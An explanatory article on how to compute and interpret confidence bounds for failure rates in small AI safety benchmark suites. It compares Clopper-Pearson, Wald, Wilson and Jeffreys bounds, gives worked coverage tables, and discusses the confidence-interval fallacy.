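# Confidence bounds on AI safety benchmark results from small test suites

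## Confidence bounds and the failure rate they estimate

A safety benchmark measures how often an AI model does something its developer doesn't want it to do. Evaluators give the model a set of test prompts, count the failures and publish the count or a percentage. A confidence bound uses the count to make a statement about untested prompts, such as "the failure rate is below 6%, with 95% confidence". The theory behind such statements dates from the 1930s, and the calculation is short and works at any sample size. However, the 95% is easy to misinterpret, and on small test suites (from about ten prompts to a few hundred) misinterpreting it can change a decision.

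### From a prompt to a failure count

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research lab of the security firm APIsec, describes how evaluators usually assemble adversarial prompts, score the model's responses for harmfulness, and compare the results with those of earlier versions or with a threshold. In a single trial, the prompt might ask for working ransomware. A grader, who may be a person or another language model, applies a scoring rule and records a failure if the reply contains usable code. Some suites instead count refusals as failures, as XSTest does for its 250 safe prompts.

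Training produces many checkpoints, or fixed versions of the model's weights, and each benchmark result applies to one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions snapshots from various points in training, as well as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the final snapshot with safeguards in place.

Public safety suites are small. Kaur reports that AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests, HarmBench 400 and StrongREJECT 313. Developers' own tests can be smaller still. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, which it has since replaced, on 150 malicious coding requests and reported that the model refused every one, according to the press article *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*. A test run with no observed failures is a clean result.

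Cost explains much of why test suites are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, note that benchmarks with expert labels often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. They cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts annotated by law students and experienced attorneys at an estimated cost of $2 million. Each trial is also expensive to run when the model acts as an agent, working through many steps with software tools. MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks. Neither benchmark is a safety suite, but safety tests that need experts or long agent runs have the same kinds of costs.

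Dividing a suite into categories reduces the sample size again. The Opus 5 card has separate evaluations for child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, election integrity and several kinds of malicious agent use, and a developer who wants to make a claim about one of these cannot count prompts from another. Bowyer and colleagues argue that results from different sub-tasks do not come from one common distribution, so each sub-task needs its own analysis at its own sample size. A suite of 400 prompts split equally among eight categories has 50 in each. From here on, the standard example is 50 prompts with no failures.

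### The failure rate and the binomial model

Let p be the failure rate, the unknown probability that the checkpoint fails on a prompt drawn in the stated way. If a run has no failures, the observed rate is 0%, but p may still be above zero. For example, a checkpoint with p = 2% has a 36% chance of passing 50 prompts without a failure.

To connect the count with p, statisticians use the binomial model. It treats the n prompts as n independent trials, each with the same probability p of failure. The number of failures X then takes the value k with probability

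P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n prompts fail. For k = 0 the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n, the probability of avoiding failure n times in a row.

Prompts can differ in difficulty and still share a common failure rate. If the evaluator draws each prompt at random from a large pool, the chance of failure on each draw is p, the average over the pool. Independence is harder to satisfy. Given p, the outcome on one prompt must carry no information about the outcome on another, and prompts written from a shared template can easily violate this. The evaluator must also fix n in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same model to the false alarms of a detector for AI-written text, warns that anyone who decides when to stop by looking at the outcomes needs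 a sequential procedure instead.

Kaur argues that the observed failure rate depends on the model's weights and also on how the evaluators chose and sent the prompts, on the scoring rule and on the sampling protocol. A stricter grader who flags borderline replies raises p without any change to the model.

The estimated failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a much older model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts and reported four prompts on which the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 estimates a failure rate per prompt. The rate per response is more relevant to users, who receive individual responses, but it cannot be calculated because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

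### Intervals, bounds and coverage

A confidence interval is a pair of limits that a fixed rule computes from the data, and "confidence" refers to the rule's success rate. In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934) described limits for a proportion p that contain p in a specified percentage of repeated samples.

Jerzy Neyman gave the idea its general form three years later in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability* (Neyman, 1937). He describes a practical statistician who performs an experiment, calculates two limits from the observations, and states that the true value lies between them. Together, these steps form a random experiment that can end in a true or false statement. If the rule gives a true statement with probability 99% whatever the unknown value is, a statistician who always follows it "will be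 correct in about 99 per cent. of all cases". Neyman allows the cases to be a thousand different problems with a thousand different parameters, so long as the calculation is right in each.

Nominal coverage is the confidence level attached to a method, usually 95%. Actual coverage is the share of repeated tests, at a given true p, in which the method's interval or bound is right. The two can differ when a method relies on an approximation, and a simulation can measure the difference. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates, generated 200 artificial test results from each rate at suite sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained the true rate. Because the true rate is unknown in a real test, a 95% guarantee is useful only if it holds at every p.

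A safety claim seldom depends on the lower limit of the failure rate. A one-sided upper bound drops that limit and applies the whole 5% allowance for error to the possibility that p is higher than the bound, which makes the bound somewhat tighter. For the four flagged prompts out of 328, Kaur's two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, while the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.8%. When a test finds no failures, the lower limit is zero in any case, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports for a setting in which repeated sampling from a model produced no harmful output.

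### Building the Clopper–Pearson upper bound

The textbook confidence interval for a proportion is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues point out that when a test finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, wrongly implying that 50 prompts leave no uncertainty about the failure rate. Statisticians call Clopper and Pearson's interval "exact" because it is derived directly from the binomial distribution, without a normal approximation.

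In *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, Scholz (2007) derives the upper bound for a run with x failures in n prompts by testing every possible value of p.

1. Pick a candidate value of p.
2. Compute the probability that a checkpoint with this failure rate would produce x failures or fewer in n prompts.
3. Discard the candidate if that probability is 5% or less, because so low a count would then be a surprise. Otherwise keep it.
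4. Repeat for all values from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the top of the range of values kept.

The probability in step 2 falls steadily as p rises, so the surviving values form one unbroken range that starts at zero. For a suite of 50 prompts, the calculation looks like this at a few candidate values:

| Candidate p | Probability of 0 failures in 50 | Probability of 0 or 1 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
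| 1% | 60.5% | 91.1% |
| 2% | 36.4% | 73.6% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 27.9% |
| 6% | 4.5% | 19.0% |
| 8% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 3.4% |

With no failures, 5% survives and 6% does not, so the bound lies between them. To find it exactly, set the probability of a clean run equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 50 with no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. The same formula gives 2.0% for the 150 refused coding requests and 0.57% for no failures on all 520 AdvBench prompts, if the binomial model holds for those suites.

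For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It follows from the natural logarithm of 0.05 being −2.996, which makes the bound equal to 1 − exp(−2.996/n). For 50 prompts, the rule gives 6% instead of 5.8%, an error on the cautious side. Drug safety specialists use it when a particular side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* introduces the rule with the reminder that the absence of an adverse event does not show that the drug is free of it.

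One failure changes the result considerably. The evaluator must now find the p at which the probabilities of zero and of one failure add up to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 + 50 · p · (1 − p)^49 = 0.05.

The solution is 9.1%, more than one and a half times the bound for a run with no failures. With two failures, the bound is 12.1%. These equations have no simple closed-form solution like the one for zero failures, but Scholz shows that the bound is always the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. In the statistical language R, qbeta(0.95, 1, 50) returns the bound for no failures and qbeta(0.95, 2, 49) returns the bound for one.

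Scholz also examines an informal way to avoid reporting a failure rate of zero when no failures are observed. The analyst treats the next trial as if it would have been the first failure and reports 1/(n + 1). For 50 prompts, that is 1/51, or 2.0%. This is defensible as a point estimate, but as an upper bound it has a confidence level of only about 63%.

The guarantee behind the Clopper–Pearson bound follows from step 3. For any true p, the bound fails to exceed p only if the test produces one of the low counts that lead the procedure to discard p, and by construction those counts have a combined probability of at most 5%. If a checkpoint's true failure rate is 10%, for example, the procedure discards that value when 50 prompts produce zero failures or one. These outcomes have a combined probability of 3.4%, so coverage at this p is 96.6%. Coverage exceeds 95% here because failures come in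 whole numbers, so the procedure can rarely use exactly its 5% allowance. Under the binomial model coverage never falls below 95%, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives that as the reason some regulatory authorities insist on exact intervals.

### The method and the result in hand

Scholz points out that the statement "The failure rate is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The 5.8% is an upper limit on how often the checkpoint will fail on future prompts under the same conditions. The 95% describes how reliably the procedure that produced this limit gives a correct one, across all the tests to which someone might apply it.

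The 95% is the long-run success rate of the rule that produced the 5.8% bound, and it applies to the rule before the data come in. Most readers instead conclude that there is a 95% chance that this checkpoint's failure rate is below 5.8%. Neyman rejected this reading. He supposed that an experimenter had already drawn the sample and computed limits of 1 and 2, and asked whether the probability that the true value lies between them equals the confidence level. "The answer is obviously in the negative," he wrote, because the true value is an unknown constant that either lies between those two numbers or does not.

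The difficulty remains even for someone who doesn't accept Neyman's strict view of probability. For the checkpoint with a true failure rate of 10%, the method gives a correct bound in 96.6% of repeated tests. But in the rare test that finds no failures, the evaluator reports a bound of 5.8%, which is always wrong for this checkpoint. Someone deciding whether to release a model has one clean result from one checkpoint and needs to know how far to trust that particular bound. The 95% describes the method, and the confidence that this result deserves may be higher or lower.

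## How often standard intervals cover the true rate on small suites

The Clopper–Pearson bound keeps its guarantee at every failure rate, but many published evaluations use other methods. Most of these are approximations, and on a small suite their actual coverage can be far below the nominal 95%. Even for a result as simple as no failures in 50 prompts, common methods give 95% upper bounds ranging from 0% to 5.8%.

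### Five methods and their formulas

Let x be the number of failures in n prompts, p̂ = x/n the observed failure rate, and z a number of standard errors. The value of z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided 95% upper bound.

The Wald interval is the textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus z standard errors:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows an approximately normal distribution.

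The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. The analyst draws n results at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and records the failure rate of the new sample. The analyst does this thousands of times (10,000 in Bowyer and colleagues' experiments) and takes the middle 95% of the recorded rates as the interval.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error differently. The Wald formula uses the standard error at the observed rate. Wilson takes each candidate value of p in turn, computes the standard error that this candidate implies, and keeps the candidate if

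|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With no failures, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²).

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval whose prior favors rates near 0 and 1. Its 95% upper bound is the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½. Clopper and Pearson's bound uses x + 1 and n − x instead, a difference of half a failure, which is small when x is 20 but large when x is 0.

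These are the one-sided 95% upper bounds for a suite of 50 prompts:

| Failures in 50 | Wald | Jeffreys | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 12.1% |

Software often prints two-sided intervals by default. The short Python example from Bowyer and colleagues does this for both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson, and on 0 failures in 50 it would give an upper limit of 7.1% for either method, which is a 97.5% one-sided bound. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit for the same data is 5.8%, so a report needs to state which kind of limit it gives.

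### Why the Wald interval fails near zero

When a run has no failures, the Wald interval for the failure rate contains only 0%, so it does not cover the true rate of any checkpoint that sometimes fails.

A checkpoint with a true failure rate of 2% passes all 50 prompts in a suite 36.4% of the time. The Wald interval then has zero width and excludes the true rate. Almost every other outcome gives an interval that contains 2%, so actual coverage is about 64%. Coverage is worse for safer checkpoints. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, 95% of runs have no failures, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 5% of the time.

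The bootstrap has the same defect. Any resample of 50 passes contains only passes, so the resampled failure rate is always zero.

Textbooks warn against using the Wald interval when few events are expected. Wu, Xu and Kim (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution*, list several versions of this warning, including one that requires at least 5 expected failures and a stricter one that requires at least 10. At a true failure rate of 2%, these rules require 250 and 500 prompts, more than most small safety suites contain. They also simulated 10,000 tests for each of several sample sizes and true rates. At a true rate of 5%, the nominal 95% Wald interval covered the true rate in 40.2% of tests with 10 trials, 78.3% with 30, 92.0% with 50, and 87.8% with 100. With 100 trials, the expected number of failures is 5, which satisfies the weaker rule, but the interval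 still missed the true rate in 12.2% of tests, more than twice the nominal 5%.

### Why coverage jumps

Coverage in this simulation fell when the sample size doubled from 50 to 100 because failures come in whole numbers. With 50 prompts and p = 5%, zero is the only low count whose Wald interval misses the true rate, and its probability is 7.7%. With 100 prompts the intervals are narrower, and those for counts of zero, one and two all miss the true rate. The combined probability of these counts is 11.8%.

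Wu and colleagues give the general formula, which makes simulation unnecessary for a single rate:

coverage at p = sum of P(X = k) over every count k whose interval contains p.

As p rises, each probability in the sum changes smoothly, but a count drops out of the sum as soon as p passes that count's upper bound. On 50 prompts there are only 51 possible counts, so a method can produce at most 51 different bounds.

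The coverage of the Jeffreys bound changes abruptly at certain true failure rates p. After a clean run, one with no failures, the bound is 3.75%, its lowest possible value. For a checkpoint with p = 3.7%, every possible result therefore gives a correct bound, and coverage is 100%. Just above 3.75%, the bound from a clean run is too low, and because clean runs make up 14.8% of runs, coverage drops to about 85%. It then recovers as p increases and clean runs become rarer, reaching 98% at p = 7.5%. At 7.6%, runs with one failure also give bounds that are too low, and coverage drops to 90%.

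On a suite of 50, Wilson coverage first drops at a true rate of 5.1%, from 100% to about 93%. Clopper–Pearson coverage stays at 100% up to 5.8%, because no result can produce a bound lower than that, and then drops to 95%, the lowest value the method allows.

The table below gives the actual coverage of the one-sided bounds at selected true rates, calculated from the binomial formula. The last two rows summarize all rates between 0 and 10%.

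| True failure rate | Wald | Jeffreys | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 63.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5.5% | 76.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 100% |
| 6% | 81.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 8% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Average, 0 to 10% | 75% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
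| Lowest, 0 to 10% | near 0% | 85% | 93% | 95% |

The Jeffreys, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals have identical coverage at true rates of 6% and 10%. Their coverage differs only where the true rate lies above one method's bound and below another's for the same count.

### Average and minimum coverage

Minimum coverage is a method's lowest coverage at any true rate in a stated range. Average coverage is the mean over that range, and depends on the weight the analyst gives each rate. In the table, every rate from 0 to 10% has equal weight. The Jeffreys bound's average coverage is slightly above its nominal 95% because its 100% coverage below 3.75% offsets its lower coverage above that rate, but for a checkpoint with a true rate of 4%, its coverage is still 87%.

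Most published coverage figures describe two-sided intervals, which can miss by falling entirely above or entirely below the true rate, so the figures need to be checked for which kind of miss they reflect. For a safety claim, the harmful error is an upper limit below the true rate. An interval entirely above the true rate makes the checkpoint look worse than it is. For example, the two-sided Wilson interval on 50 prompts has only 84% coverage when p is 0.35%, but every miss comes from a lower limit that is too high, so none would lead anyone to understate the danger.

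### From Miller's formula to Bowyer's experiment

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic when most published scores had no error bars, recommends the Wald interval for language model evaluations. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, computes the standard error from the central limit theorem, and suggests printing it in parentheses under every score. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The paper also adjusts for questions that come in related groups, which is a separate problem.

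Miller states the formula for "a large number of questions", and the worked examples meet that condition. They use benchmarks with 164 to 9,622 questions and scores between 63% and 91.5%, so they include many passes and many failures. The article does not claim that the formula works for a test of 50 prompts with no failures. An evaluator who applies it to such a result will get an interval of zero width.

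Bowyer and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to this advice. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 independent questions, drawing each true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, and compared actual with nominal coverage at levels from 80% to 99.5%. The Wald and bootstrap intervals had lower coverage than their nominal level. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one stayed close to the nominal level at every test size.

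An average error rate of 7.5% instead of 5% greatly understates how often the interval misses the true rate in safety tests. The average assumes that true failure rates are drawn uniformly, which puts only one in twenty below 5%. It therefore mostly reflects models that fail between 5% and 95% of the time, and few developers would need a confidence bound to reject such a model. At a true failure rate of 1%, the Wald interval on 100 prompts covers the true rate only about 63% of the time.

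The uniform draw also favors the Bayesian interval, which is calculated on the assumption that all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Because that assumption is exactly true in this experiment, the interval's average coverage must equal the nominal level. Bowyer and colleagues recognize the problem and test other distributions, as well as three fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 simulated tests each. They find much the same behavior. But the lowest failure rate in the fixed-rate tests is 5%, and well-trained models usually fail at that rate or less.

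They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. For a clean result, the choice makes little difference. With 0 failures in 50, the one-sided version of their Bayesian interval gives an upper bound of 5.7%, close to the Clopper–Pearson bound. They also decline to name a sample size above which the Wald interval becomes safe, because it depends too much on context. The binomial formula supports this, since 100 prompts are plenty at a true rate of 50% but far too few at 1%.

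### The evalstats simulations

The most detailed comparison for small AI evaluations is Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (September 2026), which introduces evalstats, an open-source Python package that chooses a statistical method based on data type and sample size. To set the defaults, Arawjo simulated tests at twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size. Arawjo also ran simulations with real data, drawing small random subsets from large benchmark results and treating the score on the full benchmark as the true value.

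For pass/fail data and two-sided 95% intervals, Arawjo reports:

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width (points) | Average coverage, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 | 91.0% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 95.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 95.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 97.5% |

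Wald does much worse here than in the uniform experiment because several of the fixed pass rates are near 0 or 1. Its lowest coverage, 16.6%, is close to the 18% that the binomial formula gives for ten prompts at a failure rate of 2%. Wald and the bootstrap look better on real benchmark data, probably because few models score close to 0% or 100% on those benchmarks. A safety suite that a model nearly always passes is more like the extreme cases in the simulation.

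Arawjo also ranks the methods by an interval score, where lower is better. The score is the interval's width plus, if the interval misses the true rate, 40 times the distance from the true rate to the nearest limit. Jeffreys (0.239), Wilson (0.244) and Clopper–Pearson (0.248) score similarly, while Wald does much worse (0.441). The package uses Wilson by default because Arawjo prefers a non-Bayesian method for consistency.

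For a safety bound, the parts of the score are more useful than the total. The miss penalty averages 0.018 for Clopper–Pearson, 0.035 for Wilson and 0.038 for Jeffreys, so Clopper–Pearson ranks lower only because its intervals are wider. Someone who considers an understated failure rate worse than a wide interval could reasonably reverse the ranking. The score also treats misses above and below the interval alike. The lowest failure rate in the simulation is 2%, so its "lowest coverage" column excludes any lower rates.

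The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says the project needed this cutoff for focus. It is based loosely on simulations in which tests comparing two models did not reliably control false positives at that size, and on research into correcting AI judges' errors with very few human labels. In the same simulations, however, Wilson intervals for a single rate had average coverage of 95.6% with 15 items, so the cutoff is not evidence that such intervals fail at that size. The Clopper–Pearson bound also remains valid for 14 prompts. With no failures it is 19.3%, which is high because 14 prompts provide little evidence.

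### What official guidance asks evaluators to report

Government bodies have started to ask for uncertainty estimates, but compliance remains voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced draft practices, numbered AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31, 2026. The draft aims to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. According to Arawjo, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals.

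A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, recommends a more ambitious analysis using generalized linear mixed models, regressions that can separate question difficulty from model ability. It demonstrates them on 22 models and three popular benchmarks. Such a regression could estimate almost nothing from one checkpoint and 50 passes, because no question has proved harder than any other.

In its guidance, a blog post titled *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute mainly asks evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The institute published the post on July 8, 2026, as part of a series by an international network of government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it as a case for maximum transparency. Arawjo adds that the guidance calls for "error mitigation" where a language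 model grades the answers.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), another document from the same network, excludes adversarial testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes agent evaluations, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

Arawjo complains that the official requests for 95% intervals come without advice on small samples. An evaluator who sees no failures in 50 prompts could therefore use a standard textbook formula and report a 95% confidence interval of "0% to 0%". Readers can recalculate the bound if a report gives the number of prompts, the number of failures, the method, the confidence level and whether the limit is one-sided. The numbers of prompts and failures matter most, because a reader who has them can recalculate the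 bound with a different method.

### Exact or average coverage for a claim about harm

Wald and bootstrap intervals are unsuitable for safety claims based on few failures. The choice between Clopper–Pearson and the two better approximations, Wilson and Jeffreys, is less clear-cut.

The argument for approximate intervals is that they require fewer prompts than exact ones. To claim a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence after a run with no failures, a developer needs 59 prompts with Clopper–Pearson, 52 with Wilson and 38 with Jeffreys. If each prompt is an agent task that takes a day to run and grade, running 21 fewer tasks saves a significant amount of money. An organization that tests hundreds of checkpoints with varied failure rates might also care more about its overall share of wrong bounds than about the worst case, and average coverage describes that share better.

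A checkpoint whose true failure rate is exactly 5% passes 59 prompts without a failure 4.8% of the time, 52 prompts 6.9% of the time, and 38 prompts 14.2% of the time. The Jeffreys bound requires only 38 prompts, but it lets through almost three times as many checkpoints at the 5% limit as the 59-prompt test does. A reader who sees only "95% confidence" can't tell that the evaluator made this trade.

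Average coverage also depends on an assumed distribution of failure rates. The researchers chose this distribution in the simulations, and a different choice would have produced a different average. Nobody knows the distribution for a new checkpoint, and readers outside the company can't check a guess. An evaluator with evidence about similar checkpoints can express it as an explicit prior that others can dispute. Clopper–Pearson requires only the binomial model.

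Clopper–Pearson is the better default for a published upper bound on harm. It needs seven more prompts than Wilson in the example above, and its bound is 0.7 percentage points higher on a clean suite of 50. These differences are modest, and its coverage is guaranteed whatever the true rate is. Wilson remains a good choice for charts that compare models with moderate failure rates, where errors in either direction are equally unwelcome. The Jeffreys bound is hard to defend for clean results because its coverage drops furthest when the true rate is just above the reported bound.

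Evaluators need to state which method they will use before the run. Otherwise, a developer who has seen no failures on 50 prompts could meet a 4% limit by reporting the Jeffreys bound of 3.8%, even though either of the other two bounds would exceed the limit.

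## What coverage implies for one observed result

Statisticians have argued since the 1930s about what a method's 95% coverage implies for a single result, such as the Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate after no failures on 50 prompts.

### Three kinds of conditional coverage

Coverage is the share of repeated tests in which the confidence bound holds, so it depends on which repetitions are counted. Ordinary coverage includes all of them, while conditional coverage includes only those that share a stated feature with the observed test.

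Coverage can be calculated for only the runs with a given failure count. To find the coverage for a result with no failures, an evaluator would test one checkpoint many times on fresh sets of 50 prompts, keep only the runs with no failures, and check how often the bound was right in them.

The feature can also be that a result passed a threshold, or that someone selected it for publication. Repetitions that share such a feature usually span many checkpoints, so the answer depends on how many bad checkpoints the developer tests along with the good ones.

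Finally, if every repetition uses the same 50 prompts, only the model's random sampling and the grader's judgment can vary. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt will then produce the same count every time, apart from grading errors.

A method with 95% coverage over all repetitions can have very different coverage in any of these senses, so anyone who reports conditional coverage needs to state what it is conditional on.

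### Coverage given the failure count

Every clean run on 50 prompts gives the same bound, 5.8%. This bound is right in all of a checkpoint's clean runs if the checkpoint's true failure rate is 5.8% or less, and wrong in all of them if the rate is higher. Coverage given a clean result is therefore not 95% for any checkpoint, but either 100% or 0%, depending on the checkpoint's true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Share of runs that are clean | Coverage over all runs | Coverage over clean runs |
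|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 6% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 8% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 96.6% | 0% |

In 10,000 tests of a checkpoint with a true failure rate of 6%, about 453 runs would have no failures, and each would give an upper bound below 6%. The other 9,547 or so would have at least one failure and give a bound of 9.1% or more, which is correctly above the true rate. The method achieves its stated coverage for this checkpoint, but all its errors occur in the runs that look best for the developer.

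The same is true of every other count. One failure, for example, always gives a bound of 9.1%, which is either right or wrong for a given checkpoint. Overall coverage for that checkpoint is the probability of getting a count whose bound is right.

Coverage given the count isn't something an evaluator can report, because choosing between 100% and 0% requires knowing p.

### From the method to the single result

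Most people who read "95% confidence" as the probability that the bound is right are relying on an argument like this:

1. Whatever the failure rate is, the method gives a correct bound in at least 95% of tests.
2. The evaluator used the method in this test.
3. Nothing known about this test makes its bound more or less likely to be correct than the bounds from other tests.
4. So the probability that this bound is correct is at least 95%.

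The binomial model guarantees that the method gives a correct bound 95% of the time, and the evaluator can confirm having used the method. Applying that rate to this one result also requires assuming that nothing distinguishes this test from the others. People seldom state this assumption, and the method's coverage does not support it. The evaluator knows that this run had no failures, and for any given checkpoint, the number of failures determines whether the bound is correct.

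Without that claim, the argument applies the probability for a bound not yet computed to the fixed number 5.8%, a step Neyman rejected.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this mistake the "fundamental confidence fallacy" and find it in papers written to teach researchers about intervals. One of those papers says that an interval has a 95% probability of including the true value "in the absence of any other information". The argument above depends on the same condition without stating it, but an evaluator who has seen the data always has other information.

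### Methods with correct coverage and absurd results

A method can have exactly 95% coverage and still give individual results that nobody would trust at 95%. Suppose an evaluator rolls a 20-sided die, reports a failure rate between 0% and 100% on 1 to 19, and reports an empty interval on 20. This method is right 95% of the time for every checkpoint, without running any prompts. Once the die has landed, everyone can see whether the interval is right, so neither result warrants 95% confidence.

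Morey and colleagues' main example uses ordinary methods, so it is harder for a defender of the usual reading to dismiss as a trick than the method above, which nobody would use. A 10-meter submersible has lost contact with its support ship, and rescuers want to drop a line onto a hatch at the exact middle of the submersible. They can't see it, but two air bubbles rise from it, each from a random point along its length. The rescuers want a 50% confidence interval for the position of the hatch.

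One statistician suggests the interval between the two bubbles. Both bubbles come from the same side of the hatch half the time, so this interval contains the hatch half the time. It is also the standard 50% Student's t interval for two observations. Another suggests the midpoint of the bubbles plus or minus 1.46 meters, because the midpoint falls within that distance of the hatch in half of repeated samples. A third finds the range of possible hatch positions, given that neither bubble can be more than 5 meters from the hatch, and takes the central half. A Bayesian who considered all positions equally likely beforehand would give the same interval as the third statistician.

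All three methods have 50% coverage wherever the hatch is. Their coverage differs once the rescuers see how far apart the bubbles are:

| Method | All bubble pairs | Bubbles 0.5 m apart | Bubbles 9 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the bubbles | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| Midpoint ± 1.46 m | 50% | 31% | 100% |
| Central half of the possible range | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Bubbles 9 meters apart must have come from near the two ends of the vessel, so the hatch is within half a meter of their midpoint. Bubbles half a meter apart could have come from almost anywhere along the vessel, so the hatch could be anywhere in a 9.5-meter range, and the interval between the bubbles covers only half a meter of it.

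Even the exact limits of an interval may not show how far to trust it. A fourth method uses the interval between the bubbles but cuts off impossible positions when the bubbles are far apart. It is the best of the four by the usual standard of confidence theory, which prefers methods that exclude false values more often. It gives the same interval, 1 to 1.5 meters, for bubbles at 1 and 1.5 meters as for bubbles at −3.5 and 6 meters. Such intervals contain the hatch about 5% of the time in the first case, but the interval is certain to contain it in the second.

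Nested intervals cause another problem for reading coverage as the probability that one observed interval contains the true value. The fourth method's interval and the midpoint interval have the same center, so one always lies inside the other. If each had a 50% chance of containing the hatch, the hatch would have no chance of being in the gap between them. The same problem can arise in a safety report. After a clean run on 50 prompts, the one-sided 95% bound is 5.8% and the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. Anyone who reads both as 95% probabilities has to conclude that the failure rate can't lie between 5.8% and 7.1%. Reading each as "at least 95%" avoids the contradiction in this case, but a similar reading doesn't help with the submarine intervals because their coverage is exactly 50%.

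### Replies to the objection

Neyman attached no probability to an interval once it was computed. Morey and colleagues quote his 1941 description of using an interval as a decision to "behave as if we actually knew" that it contains the true value. An evaluator following this advice would act as if the checkpoint's failure rate were below 5.8% and accept being wrong in up to 5% of tests over a career. This policy makes sense for a regulator who reviews hundreds of models, but someone with one model and one result can't use it to decide how much to trust that result.

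When Neyman first presented his theory of confidence intervals in London in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". He argued that after seeing the data, a statistician knows only that either the true value lies within the limits or something improbable has happened. For a clean run on 50 prompts, either the checkpoint's failure rate is at most 5.8% or it got a result that it would get in fewer than 5% of tests. Bowley thought that weighing these two explanations requires judging how likely each failure rate was beforehand, which Neyman wanted to avoid.

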